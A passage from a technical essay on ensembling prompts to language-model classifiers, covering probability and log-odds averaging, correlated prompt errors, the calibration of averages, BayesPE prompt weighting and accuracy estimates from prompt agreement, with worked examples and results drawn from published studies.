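Seeking disagreement for its own sake is therefore a mistake. A garbled prompt adds to the spread, but it also raises the mean Brier score. Wood and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained groups of small neural networks and groups of larger ones to recognise handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but the larger ones gave better combined predictions because each was better on its own.

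Accuracy has no such guarantee. Suppose three prompts label ten items. All three are right on four items, and only one is right on each of the other six, with each prompt right on two of those six. Every prompt then has an accuracy of 60%, but the majority vote is right on only four of the ten items. Wood and colleagues prove that, under any combination rule, the change in accuracy depends on the true labels as well as on how much the ensemble members disagree. Averaging could therefore improve Hua and colleagues' Brier score while slightly lowering accuracy.

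### Which offsets cancel

Suppose an input has a true probability of 0.5 of being positive, and three prompts add offsets of 1.0, 0.6 and 1.4 to its log-odds. They give probabilities of 0.73, 0.65 and 0.80. Averaging these probabilities gives 0.73, and so does averaging the log-odds and converting the result back to a probability. All three prompts yield the label Positive, so its vote share is 1.0. Adding a hundred more prompts with offsets scattered around 1.0 would barely change either average or the vote share.

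In the straight-line model, these prompts have a shared offset of 1.0 and individual offsets of 0, −0.4 and 0.4. Averaging removes the individual offsets, which did little harm, but leaves the shared one, which also leads to wrong labels. For an input with a true probability of 0.30, the three prompts give 0.54, 0.44 and 0.63. Both kinds of average come to 0.54 and the vote is two to one for Positive, so all three rules choose Positive for an input that is negative 70% of the time.

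Offsets in opposite directions cancel. With offsets of +1 and −1, an input with a true probability of 0.5 gets 0.73 from one prompt and 0.27 from the other, and the average is exactly 0.5. A user can make recency bias push in opposite directions by ending half of the prompts with a Positive example and half with a Negative one.

Offsets cancel exactly only when the log-odds are averaged. If the true probability is 0.90, log-odds offsets of +1 and −1 produce probabilities of 0.96 and 0.77. Averaging those probabilities gives 0.86, whereas averaging their log-odds recovers 0.90.

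### When prompts share their noise

Noise differs from item to item, and combining many prompts removes it only if different prompts make different errors on the same item. A sarcastic review, for example, might mislead the model under every wording, and combining prompts would not correct that error.

Let the noise in each prompt's log-odds have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the noise of any two prompts. The variance of the sum over K prompts is Kσ² + K(K − 1)rσ². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the mean:

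variance left = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/K)

The second term shrinks as the user adds prompts, but the first does not. The table shows the share of a single prompt's noise variance that remains.

| Correlation between prompts | 2 prompts | 5 prompts | 20 prompts | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 44% | 34% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 62% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 91% | 90% |

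At a correlation of 0.6 between prompts, going from 5 to 20 prompts takes four times as much compute but lowers the variance of the average only from 68% to 62% of a single prompt's variance. Even an unlimited number of such prompts would reduce noise no more than about 1.7 (1/0.6) independent prompts.

It is hard to estimate r without labels. Two prompts' log-odds will correlate across reviews even if their errors are independent, because both tend to be higher for positive reviews. Disagreement between prompts on the same item can be used to estimate σ²(1 − r), the part of the noise that averaging can remove. The shared part, rσ², shifts all the prompts' log-odds together, so without labels it can't be distinguished from real evidence about the item.

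Making the prompts more different should lower the correlation between them, but the evidence suggests that changing the wording has only a weak effect. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, on facts such as which company developed DirectX. When two prompts for the same kind of fact were worded more differently, BERT tended to differ more in which facts it got right with each, but the correlation between difference in wording and difference in results was only 0.25.

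Adding prompts did not always improve accuracy. With prompts mined from Wikipedia, the larger BERT model answered 37.0% of the questions correctly using either the best prompt or the best three, and 36.4% using the best five. With rewordings of a hand-written prompt, accuracy rose from 35.9% with one prompt to 37.3% with three and 38.0% with five. Jiang and colleagues added prompts in order of their accuracy on training data, so each new one was probably worse than those before it. The decline for the mined prompts may therefore be due more to weaker prompts than to correlated errors.

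### Confidence that every prompt shares

When the evidence is fairly clear, a slope above one pushes the probabilities from every prompt towards the same extreme. If every prompt gives a label a probability of 0.99, the average is also 0.99.

Averaging lowers confidence only when the ensemble members disagree about which label is most likely. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, start from the inequality that the averaged prediction's confidence is never higher than the members' mean confidence. This is because each member's confidence is the probability it gives its own top label, and it cannot give a higher probability to the label that the average chooses.

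With two labels, averaging lowers the mean confidence only when the prompts disagree about the label. The five prompts from earlier have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.65. The last prompt gave Positive 0.35, so its confidence of 0.65 is in Negative. The mean confidence is 0.78, but the average has a confidence of 0.72. The prompt that chose Negative accounts for the whole difference, because it contributes 0.35 to the average instead of 0.65, and 0.30 divided by five is 0.06.

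Averaging corrects overconfidence mainly on items where the prompts choose different labels. Suppose two prompts each label 100 items with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 75%, and they disagree on 10 of the items. The averaged prediction still has a confidence of 0.95 on the 90 items where they agree, but 0.50 on the other 10, or 0.905 overall. Its accuracy is still 75% if the user breaks ties at random, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 15.5.

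### Why calibrated prompts give an underconfident average

Conversely, even if every prompt is calibrated on its own, the average of their probabilities generally isn't.

Consider two calibrated signals that each give an item a 0.8 probability of being positive, where positive and negative items are equally common. A signal of 0.8 means odds of four to one. If the signals are independent once we know the true label, their evidence multiplies:

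4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 16/17 = 0.94

The average is still 0.8, which is too low. But if the second signal is a copy of the first, it adds no evidence and 0.8 is correct. The two signals give the same numbers in both cases, so no fixed rule that uses only these numbers can be right in both.

With balanced classes, the log-odds of K independent signals should be added, which gives K times their mean, while the log-odds of K copies of one signal should be averaged. For 15 prompts, the right multiplier on the mean could therefore lie anywhere from 1 to 15, before allowing for any overconfidence in the individual prompts. Prompts that put the same text through the same model are probably much closer to copies than to independent signals, but finding the right multiplier takes labelled data.

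The combined probability also depends on the base rate. If only 10% of items are positive, a calibrated signal of 0.8 raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36. A second independent signal of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 36 again, to 144:1, or a probability of 0.993, while the average of the two signals is still 0.8.

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that any weighted average that gives nonzero weight to two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities stay too close to the middle.

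For equal weights and two labels, we can derive this from the Brier decomposition. If a probability p is correct, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p). Call this the implied score. For a calibrated forecaster, the implied and actual scores are equal on average. When we average several forecasts:

actual score of the average = mean actual score − spread

implied score of the average = mean implied score + spread

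The first line is the Brier decomposition. The second follows because the mean of p_k² equals p̄² plus the spread. If the members are calibrated, their mean actual and implied scores are equal, so the average's actual score is better than its implied score by twice the spread. A calibrated forecast cannot do better than its implied score, so the average is calibrated only if the members never differ. Krüger proves that the underconfidence equals twice the mean disagreement for a large family of scores that includes the Brier score but not log loss.

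Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a small counterexample. Two scores are each either 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally common.

| First score | Second score | Average | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Each score is calibrated. When the first is 0.25, for example, the true probability is 0 half of the time and 0.50 the other half, so its mean is 0.25. But when the average of the scores is 0.25, the item is never positive. Averaging raises ECE from 0 to 0.125, even though it improves the Brier score from 0.188 to 0.156. The spread is 0.031, and the average's implied Brier score, 0.219, exceeds its actual Brier score by twice the spread.

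A user who looked only at ECE would reject this average, although it separates positive from negative items better than either score does. In this example, a correction fitted afterwards can fix the average completely by mapping 0.25 to 0 and 0.75 to 1, but that is not always possible. Suppose the first prompt is informative and the second is mostly noise. The score pairs (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) both average to 0.7, although the first pair is much stronger evidence for Positive. If the user keeps only the average, any correction must give both pairs the same probability.

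Wu and Gales derive a related result from their inequality about confidence. Suppose that the mean confidence of every member equals its accuracy, and that the same is true of the average. Then

accuracy of the average = its confidence ≤ members' mean confidence = members' mean accuracy

If the members and their average are all calibrated, the average cannot be more accurate than its members are on average. So if averaging calibrated members improves accuracy, which is usually the reason for doing it, the average must be underconfident.

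This result concerns only overall means, and Wu and Gales say that there is still no full theoretical answer. They also prove that averaging preserves one weak form of calibration. If every member's mean probability for each class equals that class's share of the data, the same is true of the average. Averaging such members therefore does not create an overall tilt towards one label. The average is underconfident because its high probabilities are too low and its low probabilities are too high.

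They tested the theory on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained several neural networks of each design, calibrated each network with a temperature and averaged the resulting probabilities. For all three designs shown, the average was less confident than its accuracy justified. Separately trained networks may disagree more than prompts to a single model do, so the underconfidence may be smaller for prompts.

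### How much disagreement an overconfident model needs

Prompted models are seldom calibrated, and when they are overconfident, the loss of confidence from averaging can be useful. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) notes that averaging tends to widen forecasts, which helps explain why it has worked so well for forecasts that were too narrow. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes an earlier finding that simple averages seem to do at least as well as more complex methods, even though the average is underconfident in theory.

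The two equations for the actual and implied scores tell us how much disagreement it takes to correct a given amount of overconfidence. Subtracting the second from the first gives

excess of the average = mean excess of the prompts − 2 × spread

where the excess is the actual Brier score minus the implied one. A positive excess indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The average is right overall only if the prompts' mean excess happens to be twice their spread.

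Suppose each prompt always gives its chosen label 0.95 but is right only 75% of the time. Its implied Brier score is 0.048 and its actual score is 0.228, so its excess is 0.18. Averaging would remove this excess if the spread were 0.09, which is about what it would be if exactly one of eight prompts disagreed with the rest on every item. The average would then give its label 0.84 and be right 83% of the time, so averaging would have fixed the calibration and corrected some of the errors.

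If all eight prompts agree on every item, the excess stays at 0.18. If they split evenly on many items, the average can be underconfident. The user can measure the spread on unlabelled data to find out how far averaging will reduce the excess, but she needs labels to know how large the excess was.

One result on CIFAR-100 looks like a lucky balance of this kind. Wu and Gales found that the plain average of uncorrected DenseNet-121 networks had an ECE of only 0.016, and none of their temperature corrections made a noticeable difference. For LeNet, an older and much smaller design, the same procedure left a large ECE of 0.116.

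Because this balance depends on the model and the task, forecasters often correct the average afterwards. Ranjan and Gneiting do this with a curve based on the beta distribution, which can move probabilities towards the extremes or towards the middle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that the method works for both calibrated and uncalibrated forecasts. The curve has to be fitted on cases with known outcomes, and a user with several prompts must also decide whether to correct the probabilities from each prompt or only their average.

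### Probability averages, log-odds averages and votes

The user can average the log-odds across prompts and convert the mean back into a probability. With more than two classes, she averages each label's log-probability across prompts, exponentiates the averages, and rescales them to sum to one. For the five prompts from earlier, averaging log-odds gives Positive a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.72 from averaging probabilities and a vote share of 0.80.

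The table applies the three rules to invented cases where we know the right answer. The slope is one unless the table gives another value.

| Case | True probability | Probability average | Log-odds average | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets of 1.0, 0.6 and 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Offsets of +1 and −1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Slope of 2, noise of +3 and −3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
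| Slope of 2, noise of +3 and −3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Two independent signals of 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Two copies of a signal of 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If the slope is one and the errors cancel on the log-odds scale, averaging the log-odds recovers the true probability, while averaging the probabilities gives a result too close to 0.5. If the slope is two, averaging the log-odds removes the noise but keeps all of the overconfidence. Averaging the probabilities moves the result toward 0.5 when the prompts disagree. This happens to cancel the overconfidence exactly for the input at 0.90, but the same noise moves the result too far for the input at 0.70.

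This makes the probability average the safer choice for an overconfident model when there are no labels to fit a correction. With labels, the log-odds average has a practical advantage. In the straight-line model, its remaining errors are one slope, one offset and any noise that has not cancelled, and a simple correction can estimate the slope and offset.

The log-odds average is also more sensitive to extreme values. If four prompts give Positive 0.90 and a fifth gives it 0.0001, the probability average is 0.72 but the log-odds average is 0.48, so one badly written prompt can overturn four reasonable ones. In tests of factual knowledge, Jiang and colleagues got better accuracy from averaging log-probabilities than from averaging probabilities, and they suggest that this is because averaging log-probabilities penalises answers that are very unlikely under any one prompt. However, they did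 not measure calibration, and they were choosing among thousands of possible words, most of which should be ruled out. With two labels, an extreme value is more likely to be a sign of overconfidence.

In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) look for the combined forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement over the members' mean score, whatever the outcome. This is the probability average for the Brier score and the log-odds average for log loss, and each improves its score by the same amount for every outcome. For the five prompts, the log-odds average improves log loss by 0.139 whether the review is positive or negative, while the probability average improves it by 0.060 for one outcome and 0.378 for the other.

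The averaging method with the larger guaranteed improvement may not score better on average over many items. In this example, the log-odds average has the lower log loss if the review is positive, but the probability average does if the review is negative. Wood and colleagues likewise say that averaging log-probabilities can do better or worse than averaging probabilities.

The vote share is the average of the prompts' probabilities after each is rounded to 0 or 1. The Brier decomposition therefore applies to it, but compares it with the rounded answers, not the original probabilities. If four of five prompts choose Positive and the review is positive, the rounded answers have a mean Brier score of 0.20 and a spread of 0.16, so the vote share scores 0.04. The vote share always scores at least as well as the rounded answers do on average.

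Voting rounds each prompt's probability to a label, which discards the difference between 0.51 and 0.99. How to interpret the vote share therefore depends on how the prompts' errors are related. Suppose five prompts are each right 70% of the time on each of two equally common classes. If their errors are independent, a four-to-one vote for Positive implies a probability of 0.93, so the vote share of 0.80 is too low. If the prompts are copies, they always agree, so the vote share is 1.0 even though the label is right only 70% of the time.

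## Whether weighting the prompts is enough

An equally weighted average counts a garbled prompt as much as a good one. In the earlier example, one prompt is exact and four always give 0.5. Giving the exact prompt a weight of 0.8 and each of the others 0.05 lowers the average's Brier score from 0.192 to 0.096, close to the exact prompt's score of 0.090. Even rough weights would remove most of the error that equal weighting adds.

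A weighted average of probabilities always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If three prompts give a negative review probabilities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 for the label Positive, no choice of weights can bring the average below 0.70. Weights can favour the prompts with the smallest errors, but they cannot remove an error that all the prompts share.

### How BayesPE sets the weights

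The best-known method for learning weights comes from Tonolini, Massiah and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, and is called BayesPE for short. The user runs every prompt on a small set of labelled examples. For prompt k, she adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the correct labels. Call this total Lₖ. It equals minus the number of labels times the prompt's mean log loss. BayesPE then looks for the weights wₖ, summing to one, that maximise

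Σ wₖLₖ − Σ wₖ log wₖ

The first term is largest when the best prompt has all the weight. The second term, the entropy of the weights, is largest when the weights are equal.

At the maximum, moving a little weight from one prompt to another cannot help, so the derivative, Lₖ − log wₖ − 1, must be the same for every prompt. That makes log wₖ equal to Lₖ plus a constant, and

weight of prompt k = exp(Lₖ) / (sum of exp(L) over all prompts)

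Suppose three prompts have mean log losses of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.60. With 50 labels, their total log-likelihoods are −25, −27 and −30, so the second prompt gets exp(−2) = 0.14 times the weight of the first, and the third gets exp(−5) = 0.007 times. The table gives the weights for different numbers of labels, assuming the mean losses stay the same.

| Labels | First prompt (0.50) | Second prompt (0.54) | Third prompt (0.60) |
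|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BayesPE averages the prompts equally when it has no labels and, as Tonolini and colleagues point out, picks a single prompt when it has many. Its formula is Bayes' rule under the assumptions that exactly one of the prompts gives the right probabilities for every item and that each prompt is equally likely to be that one at the start. Under these assumptions, more data should settle which prompt it is.

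(Tonolini and colleagues search for the weights numerically, in small steps and with a limit of 100, so their actual weights may be less extreme than the formula's.)

With only 50 labels, the weights depend heavily on which items happen to be in the sample. Suppose the difference between two prompts' log losses has a standard deviation of 0.3 from item to item. Over 50 items, the total difference then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √50 = 2.1, about as large as the gap between the first two prompts in the example. A slightly different sample could have given them equal weights. Confident mistakes make the weights even more sensitive to the sample. Because exp(Lₖ) is the product of the probabilities that the prompt gave to the correct labels, a prompt that gives one correct label 0.001 loses a factor of 900 on that item alone to a prompt that gives it 0.9.

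The formula also scores each prompt separately, so the weights don't reflect how well prompts complement each other. Suppose prompt A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on half of the items and 0.3 on the rest, prompt B does the reverse, and prompt C gives it 0.55 every time. C has the lowest log loss (0.60, against 0.65 for A and B), so with 50 labels it gets 90% of the weight. The weighted combination has a log loss of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for a plain average of all three and 0.51 for an average of just A and B.

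### What 50 labels bought

Tonolini and colleagues tested BayesPE on ten classification tasks: three on sentiment, three on topics, two on pairs of sentences and two on spam. They used five open models trained to follow instructions, with 7 to 40 billion parameters, and ran each with and without worked examples, for 100 experiments in total. For each task they wrote one instruction by hand, had GPT-3.5 reword it, and used its versions unedited. In each run they drew five prompts at random, fitted the weights on 50 labelled items and tested them on 200. They repeated every experiment ten times. The classes were equally common in every test set.

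They compared BayesPE with one random prompt, with equal weights, and with the single prompt that was most accurate on the 50 labelled items. The second column of the table gives their reported average change in ECE. The last two columns are plain averages of the ECEs in their appendix.

| Method | Reported change in ECE | Mean ECE, zero-shot | Mean ECE, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | – | 0.259 | 0.259 |
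| Equal weights | −20.0% | 0.257 | 0.229 |
| Best single prompt | −26.3% | 0.240 | 0.211 |
| BayesPE | −32.1% | 0.229 | 0.197 |

The appendix gives the same ranking but much smaller gains across all 100 experiments: 6% for equal weights, 13% for the best prompt and 18% for BayesPE. Calculating the percentage change for each experiment and then averaging also gives only about 6% for equal weights. It is unclear where the larger figures come from.

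Equal weighting had almost no effect in the zero-shot experiments, where the prompts were rewordings of one instruction. It raised ECE in 22 of those 50 experiments, compared with 12 of the 50 few-shot ones. In the few-shot experiments, each prompt also had its own five worked examples, so more of the prompts' errors could cancel.

BayesPE was more dependable than the alternatives. Its log loss was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best in 96 of the 100 experiments, compared with 55 for the best single prompt and 37 for equal weights. For ECE, the counts were 83, 62 and 55. But BayesPE was significantly better than all three alternatives in only 25 experiments on log loss and 16 on ECE.

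Part of BayesPE's lead over the best single prompt may not come from averaging. BayesPE scores prompts by log loss, but the single prompt was chosen by accuracy, which is a coarse measure on 50 items and ignores confidence. A single prompt chosen by log loss would have been harder to beat.

Learning the weights from more labels did not always improve on equal weights either. With Mistral 7B and no worked examples, learning them from five labels raised the log loss on Yahoo Answers, a task with ten topics, from 2.17 to 2.25. With 90 labels the loss was 2.17 again, the same as with equal weights. On DBPedia, however, learning the weights from 50 labels lowered the loss from 0.80 to 0.67.

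Weighting the prompts helps less when the prompts are more varied. In a further test on Yahoo Answers, with ten few-shot prompts and Mistral 7B, Tonolini and colleagues first varied only the instruction. Equal weights gave an ECE of 0.092, and BayesPE gave 0.081. When they also varied the worked examples and the order of the options, equal weights gave 0.084 and BayesPE stayed at 0.081, while a single random prompt gave 0.222. Someone with no labels could therefore have achieved nearly all of the improvement by varying the prompts more and weighting them equally.

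### When every prompt has the same fault

A mean ECE of about 0.2 is still very poor, and the film reviews from IMDb suggest why weighting did not lower it further. These are the few-shot results for MPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model:

| Method | ECE | Log loss | Brier score | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | 0.375 | 2.11 | 0.374 | 0.966 | 0.921 |
| Equal weights | 0.355 | 1.43 | 0.341 | 0.972 | 0.925 |
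| Best single prompt | 0.277 | 1.36 | 0.289 | 0.973 | 0.925 |
| BayesPE | 0.260 | 1.20 | 0.277 | 0.974 | 0.935 |

The model separates positive from negative reviews very well, but its probabilities are far off under every method. An F1 of 0.92 looks incompatible with such inaccurate probabilities if the cut-off is 0.50. When a classifier is right on 92% of reviews at that cut-off, each correct answer adds at most 0.25 to the Brier score and each wrong one at most 1, so the average cannot exceed 0.31. A single prompt had 0.374. Tonolini and colleagues call the measure macro-F1 and give no cut-off, but they must have used something other than 0.50, perhaps one that suits the scores better.

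If so, the F1 column shows how well the model could do with a good cut-off, and the ECE column shows how badly the usual cut-off fits. A slope above one cannot account for the difference, because accuracy would be about 92% with the cut-off in the right place, and even a model that was always certain would then have a gap of only 0.08 between its confidence and its accuracy. An offset towards one label would produce both the high AUC and the large gap.

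Falcon-40B without worked examples is a more extreme case. Its ECE on the same task was 0.490 with one prompt, 0.490 with equal weights, 0.489 with the best prompt and 0.478 with BayesPE, while its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.96. An ECE of 0.49 means the model was almost certain about nearly every review but right about only half of them. Since half of the test reviews were positive and the model ranked them so well, this can happen only if it put nearly all of them in the same class. Mistral 7B had an ECE of at most 0.052 on this task with any of the four methods, so the reviews were not the problem.

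Prior correction was designed for this pattern. BayesPE lowered MPT-30B's ECE to 0.260, from 0.355 with equal weights, presumably by giving more weight to the less tilted prompts. But on each review, its weighted prediction could be no less tilted than the prediction from the least tilted prompt.

Tonolini and colleagues did not include prior correction or temperature scaling in their comparison. They did try asking the model whether its answer was right, which worked worse than using label probabilities. They also tried learning the weights with a version of linear regression, which did about as well as BayesPE or slightly worse. Their experiments show that using 50 labels to weight prompts works better than using them to pick a prompt by accuracy, but not whether using them to fit an offset or a temperature would work better still.

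Their theory has a similar gap. They prove that disagreement between equivalent prompts sets a lower limit on the model's avoidable error. Intuitively, if two prompts should receive the same answer and do not, at least one answer is wrong. The result also holds for equal weights. But when all the prompts agree, the limit is zero, whether the model is perfect or confidently calls every review positive.

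### Tests by other researchers

Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025) provide the more useful outside test in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which of two images made from the same caption people would prefer. Their prompts gave the model different roles, such as landscape artist or graphic designer, and some reversed the order of the images. The table shows results on 14,400 pairs with known human preferences, using ten prompts and 20 labelled pairs. The last row is their own method.

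| Method | ECE | Log loss | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | 0.260 | 1.002 | 0.271 | 66.7% |
| Best single prompt | 0.127 | 0.618 | 0.152 | 81.2% |
| Equal weights | 0.142 | 0.473 | 0.151 | 80.4% |
| BayesPE | 0.114 | 0.547 | 0.147 | 81.0% |
| Weights that depend on the image | 0.091 | 0.430 | 0.135 | 82.0% |

BayesPE had a lower ECE than equal weights and a slightly better Brier score, but a clearly worse log loss. We would expect this if fitting the weights on 20 labels had put most of the weight on one or two prompts. The other prompts would then do little to correct a confident mistake by a heavily weighted prompt, and log loss penalises such mistakes heavily.

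A second experiment used pairs of images that fit the same caption equally well but show people of different backgrounds. Slyman and colleagues argue that a fair judge should have no preference, so its confidence should be 0.50. With ten prompts and 20 labels, average confidence was 0.84 for a random prompt, 0.66 for equal weights and 0.72 for BayesPE, so learning the weights undid some of the benefit of averaging. The reversed image order may explain this. If the model is biased towards the first image, prompts with opposite orders can cancel that bias when weighted equally, but cancel it less well when weighted unequally. One weakness of the test is that the weights were learned from pairs in which one image was deliberately spoiled, for example with blur or noise, and a prompt that is good at spotting damage may be no better at judging two undamaged images.

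In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) trained a model to reproduce BayesPE's probabilities in a single run, because running all the prompts was 11 to 36 times slower. With a newer version of Mistral 7B, BayesPE was well calibrated on Amazon reviews (ECE 0.021), SST-2 (0.029) and YouTube spam (0.031), but much worse on Yahoo Answers (0.194). They tested neither a single prompt nor equal weights, so we cannot tell how much the weights contributed. Mistral was also the best-calibrated model on most tasks in the original experiments, often with one prompt.

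### Weights that depend on the input

BayesPE gives a prompt the same weight for every item. Slyman and colleagues suspected that a prompt about lighting might suit photographs better than abstract art, so they let the weights vary with the image. They first turn a large set of unlabelled images into vectors with CLIP, a model that places similar images close together, and sort them into K clusters. Each cluster has its own set of prompt weights. A new image belongs to every cluster to some degree, depending on how similar it is to the cluster's centre, and

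weight of a prompt for an image = Σ (membership in cluster × prompt's weight in that cluster)

This gave the best ECE, log loss and Brier score in the table above. With 64 clusters and 200 labelled pairs, some of the weights made intuitive sense. The landscape-artist prompt had the highest weight for a cluster of fields and skies, and the graphic-designer prompt had the highest weight for scenes of space.

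The evidence that matching prompts to images caused the improvement is weaker. ECE was 0.090 with 4 clusters and 0.091 with 64, so finer matching brought nothing. The formula that Slyman and colleagues print for learning the weights also differs from BayesPE in another way. It counts the entropy term once for every labelled example, where BayesPE counts it once in total. The best weights then depend on each prompt's mean log-likelihood instead of its total:

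weight of a prompt in a cluster ∝ exp(−its mean log loss on that cluster's images)

For the three prompts with mean log losses of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.60, this gives weights of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.32, however many labelled examples there are. BayesPE gives 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01 with 50 labelled examples. If the experiments followed the printed formula, the new method may have won partly because its weights stayed closer to equal and gave the worst prompts only somewhat less weight. Running it with a single cluster would separate this effect from that of clustering, but the comparison of cluster numbers starts at four.

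For someone with a few dozen labels, this suggests a simple variation on BayesPE. Dividing each Lₖ by the same number, greater than 1, before computing the weights would keep a small sample from putting all the weight on one prompt.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Without labels, a user can still compare the prompts with each other. A prompt that often disagrees with all the others is probably bad. This idea comes from research on combining several human annotators' answers, and it can be made exact under strong assumptions.

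Suppose that positive and negative items are equally common, each prompt is equally accurate on both, and the prompts' errors are independent once we know the true label. Let a = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a perfect prompt has a = 1 and a guessing one has a = 0. For any two prompts i and j,

2 × (how often i and j agree) − 1 = aᵢ × aⱼ

The left-hand side needs no labels. Call it mᵢⱼ. With three prompts there are three such equations and three unknowns, and the solution for the first prompt is

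a₁ = √(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃)

For example, suppose the first and second prompts agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then m is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for these pairs. This gives a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so the first prompt's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the second prompt and 70% for the third.

Each prompt's vote then gets a weight of log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), based on its estimated accuracy. The weights for the three prompts are 2.2, 1.4 and 0.8. If the first prompt's vote is Positive and the other two are Negative, the weighted votes nearly cancel, and the probability of Positive is about 0.49. An unweighted vote would have given 0.33.

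*Ask Me Anything* (Arora et al., 2022) uses this approach. It estimates each prompt's accuracy from the agreement between prompts, and also estimates which prompts depend on each other, so that near-copies do not count as separate evidence.

Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models in the Loop*, vary the prompts further by asking separate questions about each item instead of rewording one question. To detect spam comments on YouTube, they ask whether the comment tells the reader to do something, whether it refers to the writer's own channel, and so on. A "yes" to either of these questions counts as a vote for spam, but a "no" doesn't count as a vote either way, because much spam lacks any given feature. A statistical model weights the votes by agreement and gives each comment a probability of being spam. Smith and colleagues then train a smaller classifier on these probabilities.

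Compared with a classifier trained on a single direct question, this raised accuracy on YouTube spam from 58.7% to 92.0% with T0++, an open model with 11 billion parameters. F1 on finding married couples in news text rose from 0.42 to 0.63. With Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, accuracy on YouTube rose from 52.8% to 77.7%, but F1 on married couples fell from 0.50 to 0.41. These figures measure the labels the final classifier chose, and Smith and colleagues did not test whether its probabilities were calibrated.

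They applied contextual calibration, Zhao and colleagues' method for correcting the label prior, to every prompt before combining the votes. This at least addresses the bias toward certain labels, which weighting the prompts does not correct. The next table compares the final classifiers with and without calibration.

| Model and task | Measure | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
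| T0++, YouTube spam | Accuracy | 95.4% | 92.0% |
| T0++, spam text messages | F1 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| T0++, married couples | F1 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Curie, YouTube spam | Accuracy | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Curie, spam text messages | F1 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Curie, married couples | F1 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The two zeros come from a classifier that found no spam messages and another that found no married couples, because the uncorrected prompts hardly ever voted. Correction fixed both. It also lowered accuracy on the couples task from 91.9% to 84.3%, but only about 7% of the pairs were married, so a classifier that labeled every pair unmarried would be about 93% accurate.

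The correction mostly lowered individual prompts' accuracy and raised their coverage, the share of items on which a prompt votes. With T0++, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points and coverage rose by 2.4. With the GPT-3 models, accuracy fell by 2 to 10.5 points and coverage rose by 40 to 70. With the two smallest GPT-3 models, many prompts then voted on nearly every item, partly because some now gave the same answer each time. Evidently, an offset estimated from "N/A" and similar inputs can overcorrect.

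### When agreement misleads

Calculating accuracy from agreement fails when prompts make the same mistakes. Suppose two prompts are copies of each other and are right 70% of the time, and a third is right 90% of the time with independent errors. The copies always agree, and each agrees with the third prompt on 66% of items. The formula then gives the copies an accuracy of 100% and the third prompt 66%, so the best prompt gets the least weight. Choosing the prompt that agrees most often with the majority fails in the same way, because the copies are the majority.

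A method that estimates dependencies, like the one in *Ask Me Anything*, could detect that two of the prompts are correlated, but not that all of them share the error equally. Suppose a model has an underlying answer for each item that is right 75% of the time, and each prompt independently returns that answer 90% of the time. Any two prompts agree on 82% of items, so the formula estimates each one's accuracy at 90%, when it is actually 70%. Three prompts that were right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would produce the same pattern of votes, so no analysis of the votes can distinguish the two cases.

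The error in the probabilities is worse than the error in the weights. When all three prompts vote Positive, the formula adds three votes of 2.2 and gives a probability of 0.999, but the label is right only 75% of the time. More prompts would bring the probability closer to 1, because the formula treats each vote as new evidence about the item when it is only new evidence about how the model labels the item.

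How close real prompts come to this case depends on the model. Smith and colleagues counted how often pairs of prompts gave the same wrong label on the YouTube comments. These shared errors were less common with T0++ than with the GPT-3 models, and Babbage, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, gave strongly correlated answers even to different questions. They could count these errors only because the comments had known labels. Even a small labelled sample would reveal the failure in the last example, because about ten of 40 items with a reported probability of 0.999 would be wrong.

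## Whether to learn a correction for each prompt or for the average

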